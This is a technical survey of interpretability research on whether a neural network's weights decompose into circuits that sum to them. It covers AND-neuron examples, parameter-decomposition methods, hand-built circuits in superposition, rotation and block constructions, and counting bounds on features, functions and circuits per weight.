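The AND neuron's incoming weights can be split into one component per input. These components, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), sum to the full weights (1, 1, 1), and the threshold stays in its own permanent component. If x₃ is absent, its component contributes nothing, so removing any part of it has no effect.

The threshold can't be divided in the same way. If each input's component took a third of it, then with x₁ and x₂ active, removing the component for x₃ would shift the threshold, as Heimersheim describes, and raise the output from 1 to 4/3.

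However, each of these components only passes its input to the neuron, which computes the AND by applying one threshold to two inputs together. Whether the components add up to the network's weights therefore depends on whether each component is supposed to handle one input or a pair of inputs.

This distinction helps explain why Heimersheim could doubt weight linearity because of shared thresholds and still count a construction by Dmitry Vaintrob, Jake Mendel and Kaarel Hänni in its favour. Hänni and colleagues develop the construction in their paper. A layer computes the AND of every pair of inputs with far fewer neurons than pairs. Each input connects with weight 1 to a random subset of the neurons, and every neuron has a threshold of 1. An input's component can be its column of the incoming matrix. For example, if x₁ feeds the first two of three neurons and x₂ feeds the last two, their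 columns are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The middle neuron receives both inputs but has a separate weight for each, so no weight is counted twice.

The readout weights can be split into one component per AND. To read off the AND of a pair of inputs, the network averages the neurons that receive both inputs, using a row of weights specific to that pair. So the inputs have one set of components and the ANDs have another, and the neurons in between belong to neither set alone. Heimersheim doesn't say which division he has in mind, but this one fits his remark.

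The incoming weights still add up when the inputs are in superposition. Each input's component is then its column multiplied by a row that reads its feature from the activations. Hänni and colleagues add these products to build the incoming matrix. Absent features cause some interference in the neurons in this case, so removing their components has a small effect. Braun and colleagues expect such constructions to satisfy parameter linearity, with an error about as large as the noise from superposition.

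### Tests on trained networks

Heimersheim wrote that he was unsure whether weight linearity holds for real networks, and he asked for projects to test it. He found the clear positive examples in the APD and SPD papers unsatisfactory because, in those examples, each weight belongs to exactly one component. He expected neurons in realistic networks to serve several components, and he knew of no trained network that works like the constructions.

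Braun and colleagues had already run one test on the toy network that appears to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, removing random halves of the components that APD had found. The output changed only slightly unless the removed half included the components for the active inputs, in which case the error rose sharply. Some components also partly handled a second input, so removing them caused larger errors whenever that input was active. The result supports the view that weight linearity holds approximately in this network, but Heimersheim and others now think that the network probably doesn't compute in superposition, so the result is weak evidence about neurons like the one in the AND example.

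Work on task arithmetic, which adds and subtracts the weight changes produced by training a model on different tasks, also provides some indirect evidence. When a commenter raised this work in the forum discussion *Attribution-based parameter decomposition*, one of APD's authors replied that such results were "suggestive of weight space linearity". These results suggest that some changes to a network can be added together, but the original network need not itself be a sum of such changes.

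Later methods have mostly kept the assumption. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026), which targets only the mechanisms used on a chosen part of the data, still requires both the sum condition and the ablation condition.

The hardest test so far is on the 67-million-parameter language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed with VPD. For each matrix, the method adds a component that contains whatever the others leave out, so the components always sum to the original weights and only the ablation condition can fail. Removing random amounts of the components classified as unimportant, with the leftover component excluded, raised the model's prediction error (cross-entropy loss) from 2.71 to 2.84.

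The researchers then used an optimiser to search for the most damaging combination, applying the same choice to a whole batch of 128 text sequences. They measured the damage by the KL divergence, which is zero when the altered model makes the same predictions as the original:

| Optimisation steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

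With enough searching, one can find supposedly unimportant components whose removal drastically changes the output. Bushnaq and colleagues say the decomposition is less robust than they would like and suspect that a better search during training would improve it.

They also argue that complete robustness is too much to expect, even of circuits that sum exactly to the weights. Suppose 10,000 inactive circuits each add noise of 0.001 to an output, with random signs. The noise mostly cancels and typically totals about 0.1. Removing only the circuits with negative noise leaves about 5,000 positive contributions that total about 5. The test therefore doesn't distinguish whether a severe failure in the worst case occurs because the language model violates weight linearity, because VPD found the wrong components, or because the right components carry the ordinary noise of superposition.

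## A construction in which the circuits do sum to the weights

In a network built by hand, the builder chooses the circuits, so the right components are known. In *Circuits in Superposition 2*, Linda Linsefors and Lucius Bushnaq pack T small networks, the circuits, into one large network. Each circuit has d neurons per layer, and the large network has D neurons per layer. Td is larger than D, so the circuits have to share neurons. Only z of the T circuits are active on any one input.

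Each weight matrix of the large network is by definition the sum of one component per circuit. Every circuit still works, up to some noise, when the weights of all the others are present, as long as there aren't too many circuits.

### How the circuits share neurons

The recipe for a layer has five steps:

1. Divide the layer's D neurons into d groups of equal size. The first neuron of every circuit goes into the first group, the second neuron into the second group, and so on. Neurons of the same circuit are often active together, and this keeps them apart.
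2. Copy each circuit neuron to S network neurons in its group, choosing them so that any two circuits share at most one neuron per group.
3. To read a circuit neuron, average its S copies.
4. For each circuit, multiply three matrices. The read-out U averages the copies in the previous layer, the circuit's own d × d matrix w acts on the averages, and the embedding E writes the results to the copies in the next layer. The product EwU is the circuit's component, and the layer's weight matrix is the sum of all T components.
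5. Reshuffle the circuits between layers, so that two circuits that share a neuron in one layer usually don't in the next.

For example, suppose circuits A and B have one neuron each per layer, and a network with four neurons per layer holds two copies of each. A multiplies its value by 3. Its copies are on neurons 1 and 2 in one layer and on neurons 2 and 4 in the next. B multiplies its value by 2, and its copies are on neurons 2 and 3, then on neurons 1 and 2. Because reading averages two copies, each of A's weights is 1.5 and each of B's is 1:

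| | From neuron 1 | From neuron 2 | From neuron 3 | From neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To neuron 1 | 0 | 1 (B) | 1 (B) | 0 |
| To neuron 2 | 1.5 (A) | 2.5 (A and B) | 1 (B) | 0 |
| To neuron 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| To neuron 4 | 1.5 (A) | 1.5 (A) | 0 | 0 |

Both circuits use the weight from neuron 2 to neuron 2, which is 2.5 because A needs 1.5 and B needs 1. Both circuits have all the weight they need, and the components still sum to the matrix.

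Sharing neurons causes errors in the activations instead. If only A is active, with a value of 1, then neurons 1 and 2 are both at 1. Neuron 4 receives 3, as it should, but neuron 2 receives 4, because B's component also responds to neuron 2. A's average is therefore 3.5 instead of 3. Neuron 1 receives 1, although only B uses it and B is inactive. A threshold of 1 at neuron 1 would remove that error, but neuron 2 has to let A's signal through.

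### Shared neurons and shared weights

Consider a network with D = 1,000, d = 4, S = 5 and T = 1,000. Together, the circuits have 4,000 neurons per layer, so 20,000 copies have to fit into 1,000 network neurons. Each network neuron serves 20 circuits on average.

The weights are much less crowded. A circuit has copies on 20 neurons in each layer, so its component has at most 20 × 20 = 400 nonzero weights. The 1,000 components together have at most 400,000 nonzero weights, while the matrix has a million weights, so on average at most 0.4 circuits use each weight. Two circuits share a weight only if they share both the neuron it comes from and the neuron it goes to.

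The rule that two circuits share at most one neuron per group limits how far this can go. Each group has 250 positions, and a circuit uses the same five positions in every group. A position can be paired with 249 others. Each circuit that uses it takes up four of those pairs, so at most 62 circuits can use the same position. With five positions per circuit, T can't exceed 250 × 62 / 5 = 3,100. If the reshuffling between layers is random, the sharing works out as follows:

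| | T = 1,000 | T = 3,100 |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits per neuron | 20 | 62 |
| Circuits per weight, on average | 0.4 | 1.24 |
| Weights that no circuit uses | 67% | 29% |
| Weights that one circuit uses | 27% | 36% |
| Weights that several circuits use | 6% | 35% |

With 1,000 circuits, every neuron is heavily shared, but only 6 percent of the weights belong to more than one circuit. Within each component, though, about a third of the weights also belong to another component. At the ceiling, the components have more nonzero entries in total than the matrix does, and they still sum to it exactly.

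The upper bound may not be reachable. Linsefors and Bushnaq note that their proof of it gives no way of reaching it. Their own method spaces a circuit's copies evenly and uses prime factors to choose spacings that can't produce two overlaps. With 250 positions and S = 6, it yields 557 circuits, while the upper bound is about 2,000. With S = 5, it yields 815, so even the example with 1,000 circuits needs a different method.

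Straight lines on a grid are enough for that. The grid holds 235 of the positions, in five columns of 47. Each circuit follows a line that takes one position from every column, wrapping from the top back to the bottom. Because 47 is prime, two different lines meet at most once. There are 47 possible slopes and 47 starting points, so there is room for 2,209 circuits.

The construction also shows that a matrix can have more rank-one pieces than rows or columns. Each component has rank up to 4, so 1,000 circuits can contribute 4,000 pieces to a matrix with 1,000 rows. The proof about 5I doesn't rule this out, because the pieces here match the whole matrix only up to interference.

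### How errors travel between circuits

The 2024 version, by Bushnaq and Mendel, spread the circuits over random directions in the activations. It estimated the interference correctly for a single layer but not for several consecutive layers, where the errors grow until they overwhelm the circuits.

Those errors travel mainly through inactive circuits. An inactive circuit should have no activations, but its weights are still in the matrix and still process any signal that leaks into it. Suppose one of the 1,000 circuits in the example is active with a signal of strength 1, and each circuit's own weights roughly preserve the size of a signal.

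1. Any other circuit has about a 10 percent chance of sharing a position with the active one, so about 100 inactive circuits do. One of the five copies they average carries the active circuit's signal, so they read 1/5 instead of 0.
2. In the next layer, those circuits apply their own weights to this error and write the result to their own neurons. Most of these neurons serve no active circuit. If the error is below the inactive circuits' threshold, the ReLU sets them to zero.
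3. The active circuit's own neurons have to stay open. After the reshuffle, about 10 of the 100 circuits share a position with the active circuit again. Each adds an error of about 1/5 to one of its five copies and so shifts its average by about 1/25.

With random signs, ten shifts of 1/25 typically add up to √10/25, or 0.13.

In general, two circuits share a position with probability of about S²d/D. The error can start from any of the z active circuits and pass through any of the T circuits, crossing two overlaps that each divide it by S. The mean squared error is therefore about zT × (S²d/D)²/S⁴ = zTd²/D², and the typical error is √(zTd²/D²). S cancels out because more copies make overlaps more frequent but weaker.

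Without the ReLU's flat part below zero, errors would also pass freely between inactive circuits and grow by a factor of √(Td/D) per layer, which is 2 in the example. With the ReLU, only about 20 of the 1,000 neurons need to be open when one circuit is active. Each further layer then adds roughly the same mean squared error to the active circuits instead of multiplying the existing error.

Reshuffling also matters, because if the circuits kept the same neighbours, all 100 would return their error and the typical total would be 0.4. The first layer is an exception because its inputs contain no errors yet, so Linsefors and Bushnaq warn that toy networks with one computational layer don't have to deal with this noise at all.

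By the same numbers, removing every inactive component changes the active circuit's average by about 0.13 in one layer, and removing only those with negative contributions leaves an error of about 0.2. So the components can be removed in any combination, as the ablation condition requires, only if one tolerates errors about as large as the noise.

### The limit on the number of circuits

If every circuit has to work on every input, the largest error has to be small, not just the typical one. The largest of n random errors is about √(2 log n) times the typical one. There are roughly Tᶻ ways to choose the active circuits, so log n is about z log T, which adds a factor of z log T under the square root. Keeping the largest error small therefore requires T to stay below about D²/(z²d²), ignoring logarithms. The 2024 version had z in place of z², but it also concluded that the number of circuits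 grows with the number of weights, not the number of neurons.

Counting positions leads to the same limit. In the worst case, an inactive circuit shares a position with all z active ones and reads z/S instead of 0, so S must be several times larger than z. T can be at most roughly D²/(S²d²). If S grows in proportion to z, this is D²/(z²d²), up to a constant.

The constant matters a lot in practice. With D = 1,000, d = 4 and one active circuit, the formula gives 62,500 circuits, but the number reached in the tests was far lower.

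### A test with rotations

*Rotations in superposition* describes a test of the construction in a network with hand-coded weights. Each circuit rotates its own two-dimensional vector five times by an angle specific to that circuit. An inactive circuit has to output zero despite small errors, and plain rotations can't ensure this because they leave the size of an error unchanged. The authors therefore gave each circuit an on-indicator, a number that is 1 if the circuit is active and 0 if it isn't, and made the rotation depend on it. In every layer, two neurons update the vector and two others correct small errors in the on-indicator by setting values below 0.25 to 0 and values above 0.75 to 1.

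The main test had D = 1,000, d = 4, S = 6 and T = 557, so the circuits' 2,228 neurons shared 1,000 network neurons. The active vectors had length 1, and an error of 1 is no better than always guessing the average. The table gives the number of successive rotations with smaller errors than that:

| Active circuits | Average circuit | Every circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 2 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
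| 3 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The worst case for one active circuit comes from testing all 557 possibilities. The worst cases for two and three active circuits come from 55,700 random combinations each, so the true worst cases might be slightly worse.

Theory and measurement agreed in the first layer with one active circuit, and more generally while errors were small. The vectors of inactive circuits had smaller errors than those of active ones, as predicted, and the on-indicators of active circuits had no error in the early layers. In later layers, the noise was far greater than the theory predicted. For one active circuit, the authors' formula gives a mean squared error of about 0.03 after the fifth rotation, but by then the network did no better than guessing.

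The authors attribute this to inactive circuits switching on. The calculation assumes that neurons used only by inactive circuits stay at zero. Once an on-indicator's error exceeds 0.25, some of those neurons activate and let more noise through, which activates more neurons. The authors call this a "seizure" and think it begins with the on-indicators of inactive circuits.

Setting S = 6 makes this easy to trigger. In the first layer, an inactive circuit that shares a position with one active circuit reads an on-indicator of 1/6, which is below 0.25, but one that shares a position with two active circuits can read 2/6, which is above 0.25. On a typical input with two active circuits, about ten of the 555 inactive ones share a position with both. More copies would help, but the spacing method could already fit no more than 557 circuits at S = 6.

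In the comments, one of the authors says the framework works when T(d/D)² is below 0.004. With D = 1,000 and d = 4, that means fewer than 250 circuits. Since 250 circuits of width 4 fit into 1,000 neurons without sharing any, the reliable range contains no superposition at this size. The test network, at 0.009, and the earlier example with 1,000 circuits, at 0.016, are both above the threshold. If the same threshold held for wider networks, a network would have to be more than 4,000 neurons wide to hold width-4 circuits with four times as many neurons in total. The author also says that networks small enough to run on a laptop leave little room for superposition.

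The test therefore supports the construction for a few layers but doesn't confirm that it scales as the theory predicts. The authors think extra layers dedicated to removing errors could keep the circuits working for longer. These layers can only clean up values from a fixed set, such as the on-indicator's 0 and 1, not a vector that can point in any direction.

### Biases and shared weights in the rotation network

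The rotation network's biases, like the AND neuron's threshold, have to stay together in a separate, permanent component. Each network neuron serves about 13 circuits, so if every circuit's component included its own copy of the bias, the total would be about 13 times too large. The method also requires all circuits in a layer to have the same biases, so circuits with different biases need rescaling first.

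The matrices had to change too. The original construction assumes that the circuits' weights are uncorrelated, so that their leaks have random signs. But the part that handles the on-indicator is identical in every rotation circuit. In the earlier example with 1,000 circuits, ten shifts of 1/25 with the same sign would add up to 0.4 instead of 0.13.

To prevent this, the authors split each circuit's weights into the average over all circuits and the circuit's deviation from that average. In their formula, each circuit adds the average weights where it has neurons and a small negative multiple of them everywhere else, so the leaks cancel on average. The matrix is still a sum over circuits, but each component now has small nonzero entries outside its own neurons.

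### Blocks that share neurons but not weights

If only one circuit is ever active, a different construction eliminates the noise. *Ping pong computation in superposition* divides the D neurons into D/d blocks of d neurons and assigns each circuit an ordered pair of blocks, i and j. The circuit's data alternates between the two blocks, moving from i to j in one layer and back to i in the next.

The d × d weights that connect block i to block j belong to only one circuit, although many circuits share each neuron. There are (D/d)² ordered pairs of blocks, so the network holds D²/d² circuits, and their weights fill this part of the matrix without overlapping.

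Some extra neurons encode which two blocks are in use. They send a large negative signal to every block except the one that should receive the data, so the ReLU sets those blocks to zero. They also supply the bias that the current circuit needs. Encoding both blocks with one neuron per block takes 2D/d extra neurons. In each layer, a binary code can replace one of the two encodings, which reduces the total to D/d plus log₂(D/d), rounded up. The network also needs two more layers than the circuits have, to move the data into the right block at the start and out of it at the end.

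The author tested up to 16,384 randomly initialised circuits of width 8, with D = 1,024 and 256 extra neurons. Together the circuits had 131,072 neurons, about 100 times the network's 1,280, and 16,384 × 64 = 1,048,576 weights, which is exactly 1,024². The binary code, which the author devised after the test, would reduce the extra neurons to 135. The tests covered only one layer, but the author considers that sufficient because a layer's output has the same format as its input.

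The circuits' components meet both conditions for weight linearity exactly. If the active circuit goes from block i to block j, a circuit that starts from another block receives only zeros. A circuit that goes from block i to another block produces a signal, but the negative signal suppresses it. Removing any part of the inactive circuits' weights therefore doesn't change the output. The selection neurons' weights have to stay in place, however, because they serve every circuit that uses a given block.

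The construction doesn't extend directly to several active circuits, since each would suppress the others' blocks. It also depends on an input that already identifies the right circuit. A discussion under the post points out that, with one active circuit, the input could carry a binary code containing that circuit's weights, and the network could be a general-purpose emulator that runs any circuit it receives. The network would then hardly need to store the circuits. To guard against this, one participant suggests considering only circuits that are very deep compared with the network's width, but calls this makeshift.

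The block construction's author is sceptical of any solution that allows noise in intermediate layers, because later layers can amplify small errors. The rotation network's seizures support this concern.

### From hand-built networks to trained ones

Bushnaq claims that circuits can share neurons and still sum to the network's weights. One working construction is enough to show this, and the block network is one. It doesn't show that training produces anything similar, and its assumptions are demanding. Only a few circuits can be active at once, inactive circuits must ignore small errors, and active ones must not amplify errors. The circuits also run independently of each other, and the input determines from the start which ones are active. The rotation post makes this last assumption for convenience, and one of its authors expects earlier layers in a real network to help determine which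 circuits later layers use.

Training can also find a different solution to the same task. *Computation in superposition* presents a hand-built network whose six neurons recognise the names of eight athletes, and each neuron responds to four of them. When the authors trained a network of the same size, only a couple of its neurons worked this way. Others worked in pairs to detect mismatched names, using scores for first and last names that cancel when the two names belong together.

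There is some evidence that noise pushes training towards circuits that each use few neurons. Linsefors expects to find such circuits in any network that computes in superposition over several layers, because a neuron that lets a signal through also lets noise through. She trained toy networks with one computational layer, and their circuits each used few neurons only when she added noise to the inputs to imitate the conditions in later layers. She calls these results preliminary and says the training objective was probably the wrong one for encouraging superposition.

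This prediction is about how many neurons each circuit uses, not how many are active. About 20 percent of the neurons in the language model GPT-2 are active at a time, far more than in the construction. But two ReLUs can combine into a function that is flat at both ends, and such a pair can block noise even while both neurons are active.

Error suppression of some kind is a more general prediction. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) argues that theory implies a network computing in superposition must correct errors in a way that favours feature directions over arbitrary ones, and presents evidence for such correction in large language models. This evidence is consistent with computation in superposition, but it doesn't show that the circuits' weights add up as they do in the construction.

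Real language models may also have fewer independent circuits than their abilities suggest. The rotation post points out that a model can store both "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" without two separate look-ups, because both facts have the same answer and can use the same neurons. In very early results from decomposing models such as GPT-2 Small, Bushnaq rarely found more rank-one circuit pieces than a layer has neurons. He expects wider models to have more circuits per neuron, but doubts that any current model comes close to one circuit per weight.

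## How many features, functions and circuits a set of weights can hold

A hand-built network shows how many circuits one design can hold, but finding a limit for every possible design takes a different kind of argument. That limit depends on what one counts. A network can have more features in its activations than it has weights, and more functions that one could read from those activations. But it can't hold more independently chosen circuits than weights, at least if the network is large and has a fixed number of bits per weight.

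### Stored features

The number of directions that fit into a layer depends on how much overlap one allows. Suppose every coordinate of every direction is +1/√D or −1/√D, with random signs. The dot product of two such directions is the average of D random signs, and the chance that it lies outside ±0.2 is at most 2e^(−D/50). T directions form about T²/2 pairs. As long as T is at most e^(D/100), the expected number of pairs that overlap too much is below one, so some choice of signs has no such pair. The number of directions grows exponentially with the width, while the number of weights in a D × D matrix grows only with its square:

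| Width D | Weights in a D × D matrix | Directions with overlaps of at most 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 22,000 |
| 2,000 | 4 million | 485 million |
| 4,000 | 16 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |

If at most two features are active, each at strength 1, these overlaps cause no mistakes. The dot product is at least 0.8 with an active feature's direction and at most 0.4 with an absent feature's, so a threshold of 0.5 tells them apart. With three active features, both dot products can be 0.6, and then no threshold separates them. Having more features active at once therefore requires smaller overlaps and a wider layer. Shi and colleagues cite a theorem that the width needed for a single linear read-out grows almost with the square of the number of active features, but only with the logarithm of the number stored.

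Sparsity also explains why 2,000 activations are enough to represent 485 million features. If only two features are active at a time, specifying which two takes about 57 bits, which is little information for 2,000 activations to carry.

The table compares the number of features with the number of weights in a matrix that receives them. Writing the features into the activations can take far more weights. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues give every feature its own column of D weights, so their features cannot outnumber their weights. For a whole network to represent more features than it has weights, some layer must create features without using separate weights for each.

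### Readable functions

Hänni and colleagues' "universal AND" network, which computes the AND of every pair of inputs, does this. Each of its T inputs feeds a random subset of neurons with a threshold of 1. To read the AND of two inputs, one averages the neurons that receive both.

If both inputs are active, all of these neurons fire and the average is at least 1. If only one is active, together with a third input, the averaged neurons that also receive the third input still fire. When each connection exists with probability p, these make up a fraction p of the averaged neurons, so the average is about p instead of 0. A smaller p reduces this error, but it also reduces the number of neurons that receive both inputs, which is about p²D, and the average is unreliable if there are too few of them.

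Hänni and colleagues prove that a width of order log⁸ T/ε² keeps every reading within ε of the correct value when the number of active inputs is limited. The number of weights is then about T times a power of log T, and one can read about T²/2 ANDs from the network. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the required width is about √T times a power of log T, so a square matrix again has T weights, up to logarithmic factors.

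For large enough T, the ANDs outnumber the weights, but the logarithms are large. As Shi and colleagues point out, log₂ T to the eighth power is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ when T is one million. A million inputs have only 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, while a layer of that width would have 2.5 × 10¹⁶ weights. With every constant set to 1, the ANDs outnumber the weights only once T reaches about 33 trillion.

However, the proof's width is far larger than the simplest case requires. If at most two of the million inputs are active, and the read-out only has to decide whether the average exceeds one half, 5,000 neurons are enough. Each input is connected to each neuron with probability 0.24, so about 288 neurons receive both inputs in any given pair. A reading can be wrong only if at least half of those neurons also receive the same third input, although on average only 24 percent do. By a standard bound, the chance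 of this is below 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ for each combination of a pair and a third input. There are 5 × 10¹⁷ combinations, so the expected number of failures is at most about 0.24, and some choice of connections has none. That network has 5 billion incoming weights and 500 billion readable ANDs, which is 100 ANDs per weight.

These ANDs are readable but not yet used. A later layer that uses one needs 288 weights for it, one for each neuron that carries it. Using all 500 billion would take 144 trillion weights.

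Hänni and colleagues also prove that random layers already make all pairwise ANDs readable. Their proof uses normally distributed weights, but weights of +1 and −1 without a threshold are enough to show the idea. For a given pair of inputs, compare the neurons where the two weights have the same sign with those where the signs differ:

- If both inputs are active, half of the same-sign neurons output 2 and the other half output 0, so they average 1. The opposite-sign neurons all output 0.
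- If only one input is active, both groups average one half.

Subtracting one average from the other gives the AND, although nobody designed or trained this layer to compute it. Hänni and colleagues therefore warn that finding a concept with a linear probe, a read-out fitted to a network's activations, may be weak evidence that the network uses the concept. They suggest this could explain the observation that probes can find arbitrary XORs of concepts in language models. The XOR of two inputs is their sum minus twice their AND, so linear probes can read the XOR wherever they can read the inputs and the AND.

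The number of readable functions is therefore a poor guide to the number of circuits. The hundred ANDs per weight don't give a hundred components per weight because, as the previous sections described, the incoming matrix divides into components by input rather than by AND.

### Functions that one can choose freely

The universal AND always computes the same list of functions. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, ask how many weights a network needs when the list can vary. Their task has T inputs and T′ outputs, and each output is the AND of some pair of inputs. A single architecture must be able to compute any such list, given suitable weights.

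Weights that take B bits to write down have 2ᴮ possible settings, and each setting makes the network compute one function. A network that can be set to compute any of N different functions therefore needs at least log₂ N bits of weights. For example, three given ANDs can be assigned to three outputs in six orders, so weights that can produce any of these orders need at least log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits. T′ ANDs have T′! orders, so the weights need at least log₂ T′! bits, which grows like T′ log T′.

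The number of bits depends on what one is free to choose. For a million inputs and a million ANDs, the count gives the following minimums:

| What one can choose | Bits per AND | 32-bit weights for all ANDs |
|---|---|---|
| Only the order of a given list | 18.5 | 0.58 million |
| The pairs, but not their order | 20.4 | 0.64 million |
| The pairs and their order | 38.9 | 1.21 million |

At this size, only the last row requires more weights than ANDs. With a fixed number of bits per weight, the other two rows eventually do too as the number of ANDs increases, because the bits needed per AND grow with the logarithm of that number. For a given list in any order, this happens at about 12 billion ANDs with 32 bits per weight, but at only about 700 with 8 bits. The limit of "no more functions than weights" therefore applies to large networks at fixed precision. With unlimited precision, a single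 weight could encode any list in its digits, though a network would still have to decode it.

The order of the outputs matters because the next layer treats different outputs differently. If only the collection of ANDs matters, Adler and Shavit obtain a weaker bound, of order T′ log(T²/2T′) bits without errors and T′ bits when the network may make some mistakes.

For ordered outputs, the bound of order T′ log T′ holds even if the network is wrong on a constant fraction of the inputs, as long as that fraction is below one half. The proof uses only functions that differ from each other on many inputs, like the codewords of an error-correcting code. If any two of these functions differ on more than 20 percent of the inputs and a network is wrong on at most 10 percent, its outputs still identify the function it was meant to compute. Adler and Shavit test only the T′ inputs that each activate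 one AND on the list. If the list is short, most inputs with two active features don't activate any AND on it, so a network that always answered zero would be right on almost all of them.

A fixed number of D × D matrices with a fixed number of bits per weight can hold about D² bits. To compute T′ freely chosen ANDs, D must therefore be at least of order √(T′ log T′), so a network of width D can compute at most about D²/log D of them. By contrast, the number of features it can store grows exponentially with D.

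The same count applies to the small networks packed into a large one in the previous section. A circuit of width d has d² weights per layer, so a network of width D can hold at most D²/d² independently chosen circuits at equal precision. The block construction reaches this limit.

### A construction close to the limit

Adler and Shavit also give a network that comes close to their bound. It needs about √T′ log T′ neurons, a constant number of layers and about T′ log² T′ weights, which take a constant number of bits each on average. Inputs and outputs are both in superposition, and at most two inputs are active. In the simplest case, each input belongs to only one AND:

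1. The network reads each input by averaging the neurons that carry it.
2. Every AND has its own random set of neurons. Its two inputs both add their readings to that set, and each neuron subtracts a threshold of 1. If both inputs are active, the neurons output about 1. Otherwise they output about 0, except where sets overlap.
3. The network averages each AND's set, which dilutes the noise from overlaps.
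4. It writes the result to a new random set for the next layer and rounds away what remains of the noise.

The values after the last step have no error, so errors don't build up when many such computations are chained.

The matrix that combines the first two steps is a sum of rank-one pieces, one per AND. Each piece's column marks the AND's set of neurons, and its row picks out the AND's two inputs. All the entries are positive or zero, so removing the pieces for false ANDs can only reduce the noise, and the final rounding removes any noise that remains. The incoming weights can therefore be divided into one piece per AND, provided the thresholds stay in place. The neuron that computes three ANDs can't be divided this way, because each of its inputs belongs to two ANDs.

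Inputs usually belong to more than one AND. If each input belongs to at most T′^(1/4) of them, a version of the same method still works. For inputs that belong to more, Adler and Shavit give each input a reusable set of neurons, as in the universal AND. They use a third method for ANDs that combine a rarely used input with a frequently used one. Allowing v active inputs instead of two multiplies the required network size by a factor of order v2ᵛ log T, so the construction is practical only when very few inputs are active at once.

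### A family of tasks, not one function

The lower bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute every list of ANDs in a family. For most lists in that family, the weights must be long. The bound doesn't apply to any particular list, because someone who knows the list in advance can build it into the architecture and needs no adjustable weights.

This explains how the universal AND can compute more ANDs than it has weights. It computes the AND of every pair, so there is no choice of pairs to specify. Adler and Shavit acknowledge that an earlier single-layer version of the universal AND outperforms their lower bound. They attribute this to its inputs and outputs not being in superposition, but they also note that their count of bits holds either way. Shi and colleagues explain it better by pointing out that computing a fixed list of all pairs is a different task from computing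 an arbitrary ordered list.

A trained language model computes only one function, so the bound doesn't directly limit how many circuits it contains. Adler and Shavit argue that the architecture before training can still compute a huge family of functions. They suggest, without proving it, that training on differently shuffled versions of a text might produce different enough functions that a text of r words would need weights of order r log r bits. The argument is most convincing for facts that don't follow from each other, such as which telephone number belongs to which person. A network has to learn each of these from the data, so each takes up some of the bits in its weights.

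Few experiments come near these limits. *Compressed Computation* trains a network on the universal AND and notes that the network is far from the limits, because the setup restricts only the number of neurons and allows plenty of weights.

### More components than weights

The number of bits in a network's weights limits what it can compute. Bushnaq's remark that there can't be more circuits than weights is about vectors in parameter space, and linear algebra gives a separate argument for it.

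If there are more components than weights, they can't be linearly independent, so at least one of them is a weighted sum of the others. Take the network with weights 4 and 6 and the components A = (1, 3), B = (2, 1) and C = (1, 2), which sum to (4, 6). Keeping 60 percent of A and 20 percent of B gives

(0.6, 1.8) + (0.4, 0.2) = (1, 2).

Two partial ablations give the same network. One keeps only C, while the other removes C completely and keeps parts of A and B that add up to exactly C. If C is sufficient for its task, the network can still perform that task after the second ablation, so removing C doesn't reliably switch the task off.

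The same thing happens in every linearly dependent set:

1. Some weighted sum of the components is zero, with at least one coefficient that isn't zero. Choose the component with the largest coefficient, ignoring signs, and divide by it. The chosen component then equals a weighted sum of the others in which every coefficient lies between −1 and 1.
2. Move the terms with negative coefficients to the other side. One side now contains all of the chosen component plus fractions of some others. The other side contains none of it, only fractions of the remaining components.
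3. Both sides are possible partial ablations, and they give the same weights. They therefore behave identically on every input.

Suppose each circuit's task must succeed whenever its component is present and fail whenever that component is absent, whatever one does to the other components. Then the components must be linearly independent, so there can't be more of them than weights. The argument still works if some weights, such as the biases, stay in place permanently, because they appear on both sides of any equation between combinations of components.

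This supports Bushnaq's remark but requires more than the ablation condition, which doesn't cover removing active components. The limit is also only an upper bound, since it would allow the three pieces of 5I.

In a large network, the compensating ablation may be hard to find, because it can involve ablating as many other components as there are weights, each by a precise fraction. A random ablation would almost never produce that combination, so more components than weights could look separate in ordinary tests. An optimiser that searches for damaging combinations might still find some that show the components are not separate.

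### Directions that need not sum to the weights

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, look for circuits without requiring them to sum to the weights. Their method, L3D, decomposes gradients rather than the weights. For each input, it measures how much the network's output differs from its output for another, randomly chosen input. It then computes the gradient of this difference, a vector whose entries give the effect of a small change in each weight. L3D learns directions in parameter space from which it can rebuild these gradients, using only a few directions per input.

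A gradient measures how much the output would change if each weight changed slightly, not how much each weight contributes now. For example, a neuron with weights (4, 0) and input (1, 1) outputs 4. The gradient of its output with respect to the weights is (1, 1), although the second weight contributes nothing. L3D also scales every direction to length one and may reverse its sign, so the sum of its directions has no particular meaning.

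Chrisman and colleagues measure the error as the length of the part of the gradient that the directions fail to rebuild, relative to the whole gradient. They report these results on toy networks:

| Network | Directions | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 5 of rank one | 19% |
| 10 overlapping circuits with 5 hidden dimensions | 10 of rank one | 6.4% |
| Squares of 5 inputs, with 4 hidden layers | 5 of rank two | 32% |

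In the first network, each direction corresponded to the weights that encode and decode one feature. The researchers attribute the error to interference on inputs with several active features. Moving the weights along one direction mainly changed the output for its feature, and moving them far enough could switch that feature off. But the researchers note that each weight in this network belongs to only one circuit, so the example doesn't test circuits that share weights.

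The second network has 10 inputs and 10 outputs, and every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, with random coefficients between 0 and 3. The weights from the hidden layer to each output therefore serve all ten inputs. L3D found one direction per input, and coefficients calculated from these directions matched the true ones with an r² of 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match.

The error in the third network is high partly because L3D was set to use only a tenth of the available coefficients, which with five directions is less than one per input on average. Chrisman and colleagues also split one attention block of a small language model into 100 directions. Many of these seemed interpretable, such as one for continuing "Once upon", but the error was 40 percent.

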